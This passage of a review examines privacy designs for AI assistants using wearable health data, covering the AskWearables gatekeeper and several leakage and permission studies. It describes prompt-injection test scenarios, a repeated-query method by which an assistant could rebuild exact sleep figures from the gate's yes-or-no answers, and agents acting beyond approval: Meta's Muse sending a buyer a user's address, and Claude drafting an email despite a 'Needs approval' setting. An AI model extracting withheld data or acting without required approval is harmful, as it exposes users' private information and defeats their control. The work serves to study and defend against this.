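1. The assistant passes on a question. A *planner*, which is a separate language model, turns it into a fixed query that specifies a measurement, one of eight calculations and a range of dates. The planner sees the question and a list of 15 available measurements, but never the user's record.
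2. A gate made of ordinary code checks the query against the user's *grant*, which sets out what this assistant may receive, for what purpose and over how long a period. The gate then picks the *release level*, meaning how much detail the assistant will get.
3. Tested code calculates the answer from the record.
4. The assistant receives the answer in a short packet, with warnings about problems such as missing days. The system logs every release and refusal.

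The gate has four release levels and uses the coarsest one that can answer the query. The examples in the table apply these levels to the woman's 14 nights.

| Release level | What the assistant receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A yes or no | Yes, she slept under six hours on at least one night |
| 1 | A rough category | Her sleep was moderately below her usual |
| 2 | Exact values | The hours she slept each night |
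| 3 | Raw samples | Each recorded sleep session in detail |

The categories at level 1 depend on the wearer's own history. The code finds the range that contains the middle half of the values from the previous 28 valid days. If that range runs from 6.5 to 7.5 hours of sleep, it is one hour wide. A six-hour night is half a width below the range, which counts as "slightly" below usual. A 5.5-hour night is one width below, which counts as "moderately" below usual, and anything more than one and a half widths below counts as "far" below usual.

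One question in the study was whether the user had slept less than six hours on any of the last seven nights. The planner chooses sleep duration, a threshold of six hours and the seven dates. If the nights lasted 7.1, 5.6, 6.8, 5.9, 7.0, 6.4 and 7.2 hours, the code finds two below the threshold. Kodathala and colleagues describe the result as a flag ("yes") and a count ("two nights"), so the assistant would receive those but none of the durations. But in the main study, the gate sent only the flag, because the count belonged to level 1. They later changed the rule so that the gate sends the count for questions about how many nights.

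A grant can also set a maximum level of detail. If a calendar assistant may receive sleep data only as rough categories and requests last night's hours, the gate returns a category such as "below usual" instead of refusing. The user fixes the purpose when she gives consent, and the assistant can't change it in a later request. In contextual integrity terms, the gate enforces part of the transmission principle in code, whereas a consumer product might only state it in a privacy notice.

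### Better answers, mostly from weaker models

Kodathala and colleagues compared three ways of giving nine models access to wearable data. One put the user's whole 45-day record in the prompt, one provided unrestricted tools for fetching data, and one used AskWearables. Each model answered 100 questions about ten invented people. Most of their records contained a problem found in real data, such as missing days or a trip across time zones.

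The models answered 97% of questions correctly with AskWearables, 83% with the whole record and 82% with open tools. One invented person carried a phone that recorded some of the same steps as her watch. She had walked 7,409 steps, but gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, added the two devices' counts together and reported 11,405. AskWearables uses data from only one device per day, so it gave the right total.

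The weaker models gained most. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 63% with the whole record to 98%, while Claude Fable 5.2 rose from 98% to 100% and GPT-6.2 Astra from 96% to 100%, gains too small to distinguish from chance. The overall gain shrinks from 14 points to about 7 after excluding cases where models used up their allowed output on the long record before answering, and one question about trends whose correct answer was set by much the same rule AskWearables uses.

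The exposure results were more mixed. For a typical question, AskWearables delivered 934 characters of health data, far fewer than the 11,630 delivered by the whole-record design but more than the 666 delivered by open tools, which let the model fetch its own data. Kodathala and colleagues argue that AskWearables still has an advantage over open tools because its grant limits what the assistant could obtain with any request.

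### Explaining a bad night to a manager

The same team ran four privacy scenarios, with 300 runs for each way of giving the assistant access to the data. The assistant leaked in 55.0% of runs when it had the whole record, 23.7% with open tools, and 0.3% (one run) with AskWearables.

| Scenario | Whole record | Open tools | AskWearables |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants a message to her manager explained by her sleep | 41% | 35% | 1% |
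| User asks a sleep-coaching assistant about her weight and resting heart rate | 81% | 52% | 0% |
| The data contains a hostile instruction | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| The request contains a hostile instruction | 25% | 8% | 0% |

In the manager scenario, a user asks a scheduling assistant to write a message moving a meeting and to use her sleep data to explain the change. She knows that her manager will read the message. The researchers counted a leak if the draft contained sleep figures, her weight or any other measurement. With AskWearables, the assistant received only a rough category, so it could write that she had been sleeping worse than usual but had no figures to include.

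The only leak was a draft that said the user had slept "about 5 hours". AskWearables hadn't released that number, so the model must have made it up. An invented figure reveals nothing from the user's record, but it could still embarrass someone whose manager believed it.

The near-zero leakage was close to guaranteed because, in every scenario, the researchers chose a grant that withheld everything they would count as a leak. The result shows that the gate worked and that models rarely invented figures, but it does not show that users or wearers generally would choose those grants.

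Some of the leaks may also not have been privacy violations. In the sleep-coaching scenario, the user asks about her own weight and heart rate before seeing a doctor, and a correct answer counts as a leak because the assistant's role covers only sleep. In the manager scenario, the recipient is someone other than the user, but the user had asked the assistant to use her sleep data. These two scenarios account for 92 of the 165 leaks with the whole record and 65 of the 71 with open tools. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that both scenarios measure disclosure beyond the assistant's role, not harm to the user.

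Leak rates also varied widely by model. The six open-weight models leaked in 68% of their runs with the whole record and 29% with open tools. The three leading commercial models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, together leaked once in 60 runs in each condition. For someone using one of those three, this study gives little reason to expect fewer leaks from a gatekeeper. The better reason to want one is to reduce the data the provider receives, since the provider receives the same data however rarely the model leaks it.

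### What the gatekeeper costs and can't prevent

AskWearables did worse on questions that its makers hadn't written. Kodathala and colleagues took 180 questions from an outside benchmark for the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA), an earlier system that writes code to analyse wearable data. On the 120 questions that AskWearables could in principle answer, accuracy was 50%, compared with 56% for the whole record. Accuracy dropped most for some of the best models, with GPT-6.2 Astra falling from 65% to 45%.

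Much of the loss came from releasing too little. In 191 runs, the model received a yes or no when the question required a number of days. In another 108, the question used the term "heart rate", which the grant excluded, although the resting heart rate it allowed would have supplied the answer. The deployed version fixes some of this. With six open-weight models and new PHIA questions, it did as well as releasing the whole record (both 55%) when the researchers scored the questions as worded. It still trailed, 40% to 47%, when they used PHIA's answer key, which sometimes defines sleep or a period of days differently.

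On the 60 questions outside AskWearables' range, models with AskWearables said they didn't know 84% of the time, compared with 48% for models with the whole record. But the whole record contained enough information to answer 26 of those questions. A user who asked for her median hours of sleep would get no answer, and the scoring would count that as a success.

All three researchers work for Sports Vision AI, and they designed the system, most of the questions and the scoring rules. The ten people in the main accuracy and privacy tests were synthetic. An early version of the leak detector was wrong about 15 of the 22 manager messages it flagged in a checked sample, mainly because it counted what the assistant had told the user as well as the draft for the manager. The researchers corrected it but didn't check the new version on a fresh sample. But they published their code and records, and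 the paper's abstract includes the outside benchmark results that count against their system.

A gatekeeper also leaves some information exposed. The planner never receives the record, but it does receive the question, and "Has my sleep recovered since the miscarriage?" reveals more than most sleep records. Coarse answers can also reveal information, since an unusual heart-rate category may suggest illness.

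An assistant could recover precise data from the coarse levels by asking repeated questions. If it were allowed only yes-or-no answers, it could ask whether last night's sleep was under six hours, then, depending on the answer, under three or nine, halving the remaining range each time. Ten answers would be enough to determine the length of any night's sleep up to 12 hours to the minute. The gate can limit how many packets an assistant gets per day, but Kodathala and colleagues didn't test the limit or try this kind of reconstruction.

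### When the assistant remembers

AskWearables controls what an assistant reads from the record, but not what it stores or shares afterwards. With ChatGPT's memory, a fact from a conversation about tiredness could appear in a letter months later.

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this kind of memory with ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts on topics such as health, money and relationships. Models then wrote messages on each person's behalf to recipients such as a landlord, doctor or bank. One draft to a loan officer included the applicant's weight loss from 102 to 85 kilograms.

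The researchers counted a fact as violated if the model disclosed it even once where it didn't belong. For GPT-5, the proportion of violated facts was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when they ran each task five times. These figures are shares of facts, not of messages, so they can be high even if each message is unlikely to leak anything. A fact with a 1% chance of being leaked in each message has a 33% chance of being leaked at least once in 40, if the chances are independent. Newer models may leak less per message, but small risks will still add up for someone who uses an assistant every day.

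The eight models' violation rates ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o's rate was low partly because it shared only 44% of the facts that recipients needed. Telling GPT-5 to be more careful also reduced both violations and useful disclosures. Models often chose the right subject but shared the wrong amount of detail. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the necessary financial facts, but also 14% of those it should have withheld.

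In the same experiment, GPT-5's violations rose steadily as the researchers added facts it should withhold, even though the number of necessary facts stayed the same. Kodathala and colleagues report that *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace assistants, also found more violations when the model's input contained more information. A gate that keeps irrelevant readings out of the input should therefore reduce leaks by models that can't reliably filter them.

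*Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same memory test and found that further training for helpfulness could weaken a model's ability to tell necessary facts from inappropriate ones. In one example, the model included an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) examines whether grouping memories by subject changes what models disclose. *BenchPreS*, by Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), tests whether models hold back a user's remembered preferences when writing to someone else.

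### Agents with access to everything

The largest of the recent tests, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives assistants working copies of 11 everyday services, including email, calendars and WhatsApp. It tested 12 agents, each a language model combined with software that lets it act, on 936 tasks. The proportion of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The software also made a difference, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code.

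These rates are much higher than the two leaks in 120 runs that Kodathala and colleagues found with leading models. Much of the difference probably comes from how Guo and colleagues chose their tasks. They reworded ordinary requests to make oversharing more tempting, without asking for private information, and kept only the tasks on which another agent had leaked. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but neither it nor Kodathala and colleagues' four short scenarios can show how often an agent leaks in ordinary use.

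How much agents leaked also depended on the kind of information. They leaked 85% of the personal preferences they should have protected and 77% of the booking details, but only 17% of the credit-card information. They were also relatively careful with medical information. Guo and colleagues' list of 39 protected types includes diagnoses and prescriptions, but not sleep, steps or heart rate. Agents might treat a sleep record as medical information and guard it, or as an everyday habit and pass it on. The wearers who called their step counts harmless saw them as an everyday habit, and models might well do the same.

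### Whose norms the tests encode

Every leakage rate depends on someone's decision about what the assistant should have withheld. In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research studied assistants that fill in online forms, and based most of those decisions on human ratings. Eight people rated 714 combinations of 51 types of personal information and 14 kinds of form, judging whether each form could serve its purpose without the information.

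The researchers treated information as necessary only if none of the eight disagreed, and followed the law instead of the ratings where the law settled the matter. This left 87 combinations marked "yes", 470 "no" and 185 "unsure". Those figures add up to 742, so at least one of them must be wrong. An assistant could ask the user instead of deciding, and the researchers counted that as correct for the unsure cases.

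When a single Gemini Ultra model was told to withhold sensitive answers, it still filled in 21% of the fields it should have left blank. Adding a separate supervisor that approved each field first cut this error rate to 3%. When the supervisor wrote out the sender, recipient and relevant norms before deciding, the rate fell to 1%, and the assistant correctly completed 86% of the necessary fields, compared with 79% for the single model. With the smaller Gemini Pro, however, the error rate was higher when the supervisor reasoned about norms (4%) than when it didn't (1%), though the assistant completed more of the necessary fields.

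Necessity is a narrower standard than appropriateness. A runner may be glad for her partner to know that she slept badly, even though the training plan would work without that information. Eight raters are also too few to establish a society's norms, and they differed considerably in how much they thought was necessary. The study covered only norms in the United States.

Later tests covered many more situations by having language models supply the judgments.

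| Test | Who decided what was appropriate |
|---|---|
| Form-filling study | Eight raters, with laws taking priority |
| CIMemories | GPT-5 playing three kinds of people |
| AgentCIScope | GPT-5.4 playing three kinds of people, plus a check against privacy laws and policies |
| AskWearables | The researchers, through the grants they wrote |

The three kinds of people are privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned", the same classes that Bourgeus and colleagues used for their Flemish respondents. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each fact ten times in each role and kept only unanimous verdicts. On average, about 56 of a person's 147 facts had no label for a given task. The scores therefore leave out the disputed cases, which probably include many decisions about sleep and steps.

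Agreement among three roles played by one model is also weaker evidence than agreement among three people, because the roles share whatever the model has learned. Even the best model in Flemings and Annavaram's study got most of real people's answers about data sharing wrong. Clear cases should be easier, and a human check of AgentCIScope supports this, with agreement on 94% of 157 protected items. But the researchers describe only one annotator, who thought, for instance, that hotel staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences.

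Tests can't rely on laws alone to judge how assistants handle wearable data. AgentCIScope draws on seven laws, including HIPAA, which doesn't cover a sleep record that someone connects to a consumer assistant. A test built on HIPAA could count a doctor's disclosure as a violation but have no rule for the same disclosure by ChatGPT.

None of these tests asked wearers to judge the messages that assistants wrote about them. Researchers could start with the message to the manager, showing people three drafts and asking which are appropriate. One draft would say only that the user slept badly, another that she has slept worse than usual for two weeks, and the third that she has averaged five hours and ten minutes of sleep. If most people accepted exact sleep figures when the user had asked for her sleep data to be used, up to 31 of the 165 leaks with the whole record and up to 26 of the 71 with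 open tools would no longer count as leaks.

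## Designing assistants for wearable data

Nobody has yet tested a complete privacy design for AI assistants with wearable users. Designers can still draw on experiments with permission prompts, tests of gatekeeping software, and a study of what people would let an AI share for them. Every design choice has drawbacks for the user or the company.

### How much of the record to read

An assistant should read only the data needed to answer the user's question, because its maker can't leak or reuse readings the maker never received. Kodathala and colleagues' gatekeeper, AskWearables, uses ordinary code to enforce this. It releases the least detail that answers the question, within the limits the user has set.

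The drawback is a worse answer when the designers didn't foresee the question. On such questions, AskWearables did worse than models that had the whole record. Kodathala and colleagues have since reduced the problem. If an assistant requests a measurement that the user hasn't allowed, their revised system names a related one that the user has allowed, such as resting heart rate in place of heart rate.

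Where the gate runs also affects how much data the AI provider receives. A gate on OpenAI's servers could keep sleep figures out of a message to a manager, but OpenAI would still hold the record. A gate on the phone would keep most of the record from OpenAI as well. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an AI agent's permissions, and only one treated the agent's provider as a possible risk to the user's data.

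### Asking every time, once or never again

People stop reading prompts that appear too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that people aren't reading them. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt asked them to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, and the refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

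Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and those with long sessions may have been less careful from the start. Still, Claude Code's ordinary users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan describes a whole course of action and probably comes up less often, so people have more reason to read it.

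Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested prompts by having 113 Americans outside the software industry supervise an imagined assistant through a day of email and travel tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

| How people gave permission | Participants | Excess actions blocked |
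|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 34 | 60% |
| Decided only the actions that a language model flagged | 44 | 54% |
| Set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action | 35 | 40% |

The advance rules protected people least. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions when the assistant asked. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Even counting the people who chose "never", the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 who had to approve each action (35%). However, Yan recruited some of the rules group later, so the assignment was not fully random.

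The people who decided on every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they saw only 18 prompts, each describing in plain language the data, recipient or sum of money involved. If ChatGPT prompted the woman every time and she asked it two health questions a day, she would see more than 50 prompts in under four weeks. Prompts spread over weeks may dull attention less than 50 in one session, but few would contain anything new to her.

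The problem with allowing everything is that people grant more than a task needs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports the decisions of 203 Americans training an imagined assistant. For data going to a fitness-tracking tool, they chose "always share" 49% of the time and "yes, but ask me next time" 35% of the time. When they wrongly believed that a task needed some data, they shared it in 78% of cases, compared with 38% when they recognized that it was unnecessary. A prompt should therefore explain what each type of data is for, and the explanation should come from the gate rather than the assistant, which could call any data necessary.

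Only 2 of the 35 participants who set rules in Yan's study (6%) chose "allow" for private information, compared with the 49% who would always share data with a fitness tool. Yan's category also covered bank records and private messages, so people seem more willing to give standing permission for one narrow use than for a broad category of data.

A *just-in-time notice*, which appears when the software is about to use the data, can also make a request specific. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which Android users withdrew consent far more often when apps made detailed requests during use than when apps asked for broad permission at installation.

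Asking once for each purpose seems the best compromise. The first time the woman asks about her sleep, ChatGPT would ask to use her sleep data to answer questions about sleep, and it would ask again only if the purpose, the recipient or the type of data changed. ConLeash, the permission system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), similarly reuses an approval only within set limits. However, the software has to recognise when a purpose has changed, and it will sometimes get this wrong. A classifier that Yan built to sort an agent's tools by their consequences let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

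### Health data in ordinary conversation

OpenAI made connected health data available in every conversation because most health questions came up outside the separate health space. That is a good reason to let ChatGPT use sleep data wherever someone asks about their health, but not when they ask about dinner.

A better default would depend on the question. ChatGPT could use the data for a health question in any chat and ignore it otherwise. In doubtful cases, such as when a user asks why she can't concentrate at work, it could offer to check her sleep data and wait for her to agree before looking. These offers are also prompts, so they would have to be rare. This default would miss some useful connections, and people who mind that more than the intrusion could turn on wider use. Updates that ChatGPT sends unasked need a separate setting, because a user who agrees to have her data used in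 answers hasn't agreed to let ChatGPT start conversations about it.

### Before anything goes to someone else

In September 2026, Matt Robb posted screenshots showing that Muse, Meta's new AI agent, had agreed a price for his Facebook Marketplace listing, given the buyer his address and arranged a pickup. He hadn't realised that anyone was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted that nobody yet knew whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on permission Robb had already given.

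*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the incident raised questions about how much access agents should have. But less access wouldn't have solved the problem, because a buyer who collects something needs the address. Robb needed to see the message before the agent sent it, whichever account of his permissions is right.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about whether they could undo an action as well as whether they had allowed it. A user can't take back a sleep record once a running partner has read it, so an assistant should show the recipient and the final text and ask for confirmation before sending anyone wearable data. Yan's results suggest that people read prompts like this. Of the 34 participants who decided on every action, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only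 7 approved a public post announcing that they were travelling.

The same rule should apply to apps. If ChatGPT passes a bedtime to a calendar, the calendar's maker receives that data under its own terms, and colleagues may be able to see the entry.

A setting must also do what its label suggests. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in May and June 2026, it created an email draft without asking them, even though they had chosen "Needs approval". A draft does little harm, but a user who relied on that label to protect her sleep data would be mistaken about what the setting did.

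### What people would let an AI say for them

A confirmation screen works better if the draft is already close to what the user would accept. In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, which first appeared in 2025, Guo and colleagues studied what people find acceptable to share. They recruited 169 American adults through an online panel and gave each about ten scenarios from a set of 60, in which someone shared private information about themselves or another person.

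For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifying information. The vaguest version in one scenario read, "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing version included her name, where she jogged, which support group she attended and that she had started therapy. Participants accepted or rejected each version. The researchers randomly assigned them to judge as the sender, the recipient or the subject, and to imagine that either the sender or the sender's AI assistant was sharing the information.

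In 72% of the 1,650 sets of nine answers, the participant accepted some versions and rejected others, so a single switch for sharing health information wouldn't let people set such limits.

People were less tolerant of identifying information when an AI handled the sharing, but they were no less willing to share overall and no more sensitive to detail. People sharing their own information were about 24 percentage points less likely to accept a message that named them, unless it was very detailed, in which case the researchers found no reliable difference. Recipients of such messages were 28 to 30 points less likely to accept them. When the message was about someone else, recipients accepted fully identifying versions 13 to 15 points less often but detailed anonymous ones 14 to 16 points more often.

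The drop for people's own information may have another cause. In one scenario, the identifying version began "Jane here", so participants may have objected to an AI posing as Jane rather than to the use of her name. Identification probably also matters in itself, since the effect appeared, more weakly, when the message was about someone else.

The running partner already knows whose training plan it is, so removing the woman's name would not help. The assistant can protect her only by leaving out detail. If she has told ChatGPT that her baby was ill or that her husband snores, the assistant should also leave the baby and husband out of the message.

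Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring need for privacy reacted more strongly to identifying information but weren't less accepting overall. Age and attitudes to AI made no detectable difference. The scenarios were hypothetical and all breached a common privacy norm, so people may agree more about everyday sharing.

### Common norms or learned preferences

Two people judging the same scenario in the same role gave the same answer for only 59% of the versions. The same person's answers in two different scenarios matched 64% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement in both cases. A default based on the average person would therefore be wrong for many users, and a profile learned from one situation would be only slightly more accurate in another.

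*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports more hopeful results than Guo and colleagues. Its software predicted people's decisions with 67% accuracy without data on their earlier choices and 85% with it. The tasks are probably the main reason its results were better. They were mostly everyday errands, and about half the participants gave the same answer for all their health and fitness data, whereas Guo and colleagues deliberately chose awkward cases. Even at 85%, the software gets about one decision in seven wrong, which is too many for messages to a manager.

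In the same study, 97% of participants at least once shared data that a task didn't need. An assistant trained on such choices would treat these mistakes as the user's preferences and overshare on her behalf.

The record of a user's sharing choices is sensitive too. If it shows that a woman stopped sharing her menstrual cycle with a fitness app in March, someone could guess that she was pregnant without seeing any of her readings. The software that predicts these choices also compares each user with others, so a company would have to collect many people's choices in one place. But it may not need many from each person. Using between one and four earlier requests raised accuracy by about 11%, so a short list kept on the phone might provide much of the benefit.

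Common norms are most useful for deciding what to refuse, as the Flemish ratings suggested. For everything else, the woman's stated rules are safer than guesses about her, as long as she can read and change them. The assistant could use predictions to suggest a rule ("Leave weight out of messages to friends?") but not to put it into effect. Guo and colleagues likewise warn against letting an AI rely solely on a profile, past sharing or passive observation to decide what to disclose.

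### Memories and training

With memory, the woman doesn't have to explain every week that her baby wakes at four. But each stored fact could turn up in the wrong letter, and in the tests of assistants with memory, such leaks built up with use. A cautious design would create no memories from chats that use wearable data unless she chose to save one. She could save "the baby wakes at four" without her nightly hours of sleep, and give it an expiry date. The coach would then remember less, which some users would find maddening.

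Assistants should ask users separately whether their health conversations may be used for training, with "no" as the default. The Flemish respondents' average rating for developing new functions was close to neutral, and individuals differed widely, so a company can't assume that a given user would agree. The decision is also hard to reverse, since opting out of ChatGPT's training doesn't affect data that OpenAI has already used. The drawback is that the company would have fewer conversations to learn from, all from people who readily agree to this use, so the model might improve less for everyone else.

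### Announcing new terms

A company that wants to use health data in a new way should say so inside the assistant before the change takes effect, and show the old and new terms together. A notice might read: "We have not trained our models on chats about your sleep. May we do so from 1 January?" If the user didn't answer, the old terms would still apply to her existing conversations, and the connector would pause when the new terms began.

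Pausing would annoy people who missed the notice, and the company would have to run two sets of terms for a while. Notices lose their effect if they arrive too often, so they should appear only when the recipient, the type of data or the conditions of use change. By that standard, OpenAI would have sent only about three in 2026. Each notice should include a button to disconnect. Only six of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly allowed users to change or withdraw a permission later, although commercial assistants generally did better.

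### Three requests under one design

Suppose the woman has connected her ring to an assistant that follows these rules. She asks for a restaurant near the station, a training plan to send to her running partner, and advice after a week of poor sleep.

| Step | Recipient and purpose | Release level | Ask her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a restaurant | None | Nothing | No |
| Write the training plan | OpenAI, for training advice | Exact values for recent runs (level 2), a rough category for sleep (level 1) | Once, the first time she wants training advice |
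| Send the plan | Her running partner, so that they can train together | The plan, with no readings | Every time, showing the final text |
| Explain the poor sleep | OpenAI, for sleep advice | Exact values for seven nights (level 2), a rough category for resting heart rate (level 1) | Once for sleep, and once more for heart rate |

To suggest a restaurant, ChatGPT needs her location and food preferences. Her sleep data might be a reason to suggest somewhere quiet that serves early, but she can ask for that herself if she wants it. If the assistant books a table, the restaurant gets a name, a time and the number of guests.

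**The training plan.** To set sensible distances, the assistant needs to know how far she has run lately, and rough categories aren't precise enough. For sleep, "below usual" is enough to justify an easy first week. The finished plan contains no readings, but if it starts with three kilometres, her partner will realise that she has barely run since August. The assistant should point this out in the preview and offer a version without the easy first week, which she could do alone. She should then send the plan herself, from her own account, which also avoids having an AI pose as her.

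When a user asks why she is sleeping badly, a rough category such as "poor" would tell her only what she already knows. To notice that she goes to bed later at weekends, the assistant needs each night's sleep times, but for seven nights rather than six weeks. Her resting heart rate could help distinguish a late bedtime from an infection. It could also suggest drinking or pregnancy, so the assistant should explain why it wants her heart rate and still answer if she refuses to share it.

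### Three objections

Asking for permission too often could drive people to less protected ways of sharing their data. Programmers already avoid such questions in Claude Code, where Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A wearer who tired of questions could upload a full export file with years of readings, or switch to an assistant that never asks. Nobody has measured how many wearers would do either. This risk is a good argument against asking every time, but a weaker one against the design above, which asks her a few questions in the first weeks and then mostly when she sends something. Some workarounds are also better for privacy, since a screenshot of one week reveals less than most connectors do.

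Coarse data could also hide a warning sign under AskWearables' rules. Suppose a wearer who normally sleeps about seven hours starts sleeping five and a half every night. After eight nights, the short ones make up more than a quarter of the 28 that set her usual range, so the bottom of that range falls to five and a half hours. If the system compares each night with the nights before it, it will label the ninth short night "within usual". Comparing this week with the month before her sleep got worse would avoid the mistake, and AskWearables can already compare two periods without releasing exact values.

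The version that Kodathala and colleagues tested also refuses questions about sleep-apnoea events, which it treats as especially sensitive. For someone who is always tired, a record of interrupted breathing may be the most useful data on the phone. The assistant could tell everyone who asks about tiredness that they can add this category. It should not limit the suggestion to people with such events on record, because that would reveal what the gate was withholding. Urgent warnings can go straight from the device to the wearer. We still don't know whether coarse data leads to worse health advice, since the tests of AskWearables measured only whether models answered factual questions correctly.

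The hardest objection to answer is that on-screen controls can't guarantee how a company will handle data later. OpenAI could change what "no training" covers, or a court could order it to hand over conversations. A gate on the phone protects the readings it holds back, but not the bedtimes that end up in the conversation.

Better records would at least make broken promises easier to prove. AskWearables writes a receipt for every release of data and links it to the one before, so anyone checking the chain can detect later changes. With these receipts, the woman could show that OpenAI had received her sleep times for advice about sleep, under a permission that covered nothing else. The receipts wouldn't record what the company did with the data afterwards. Probably only an outside audit or a court case would uncover that.
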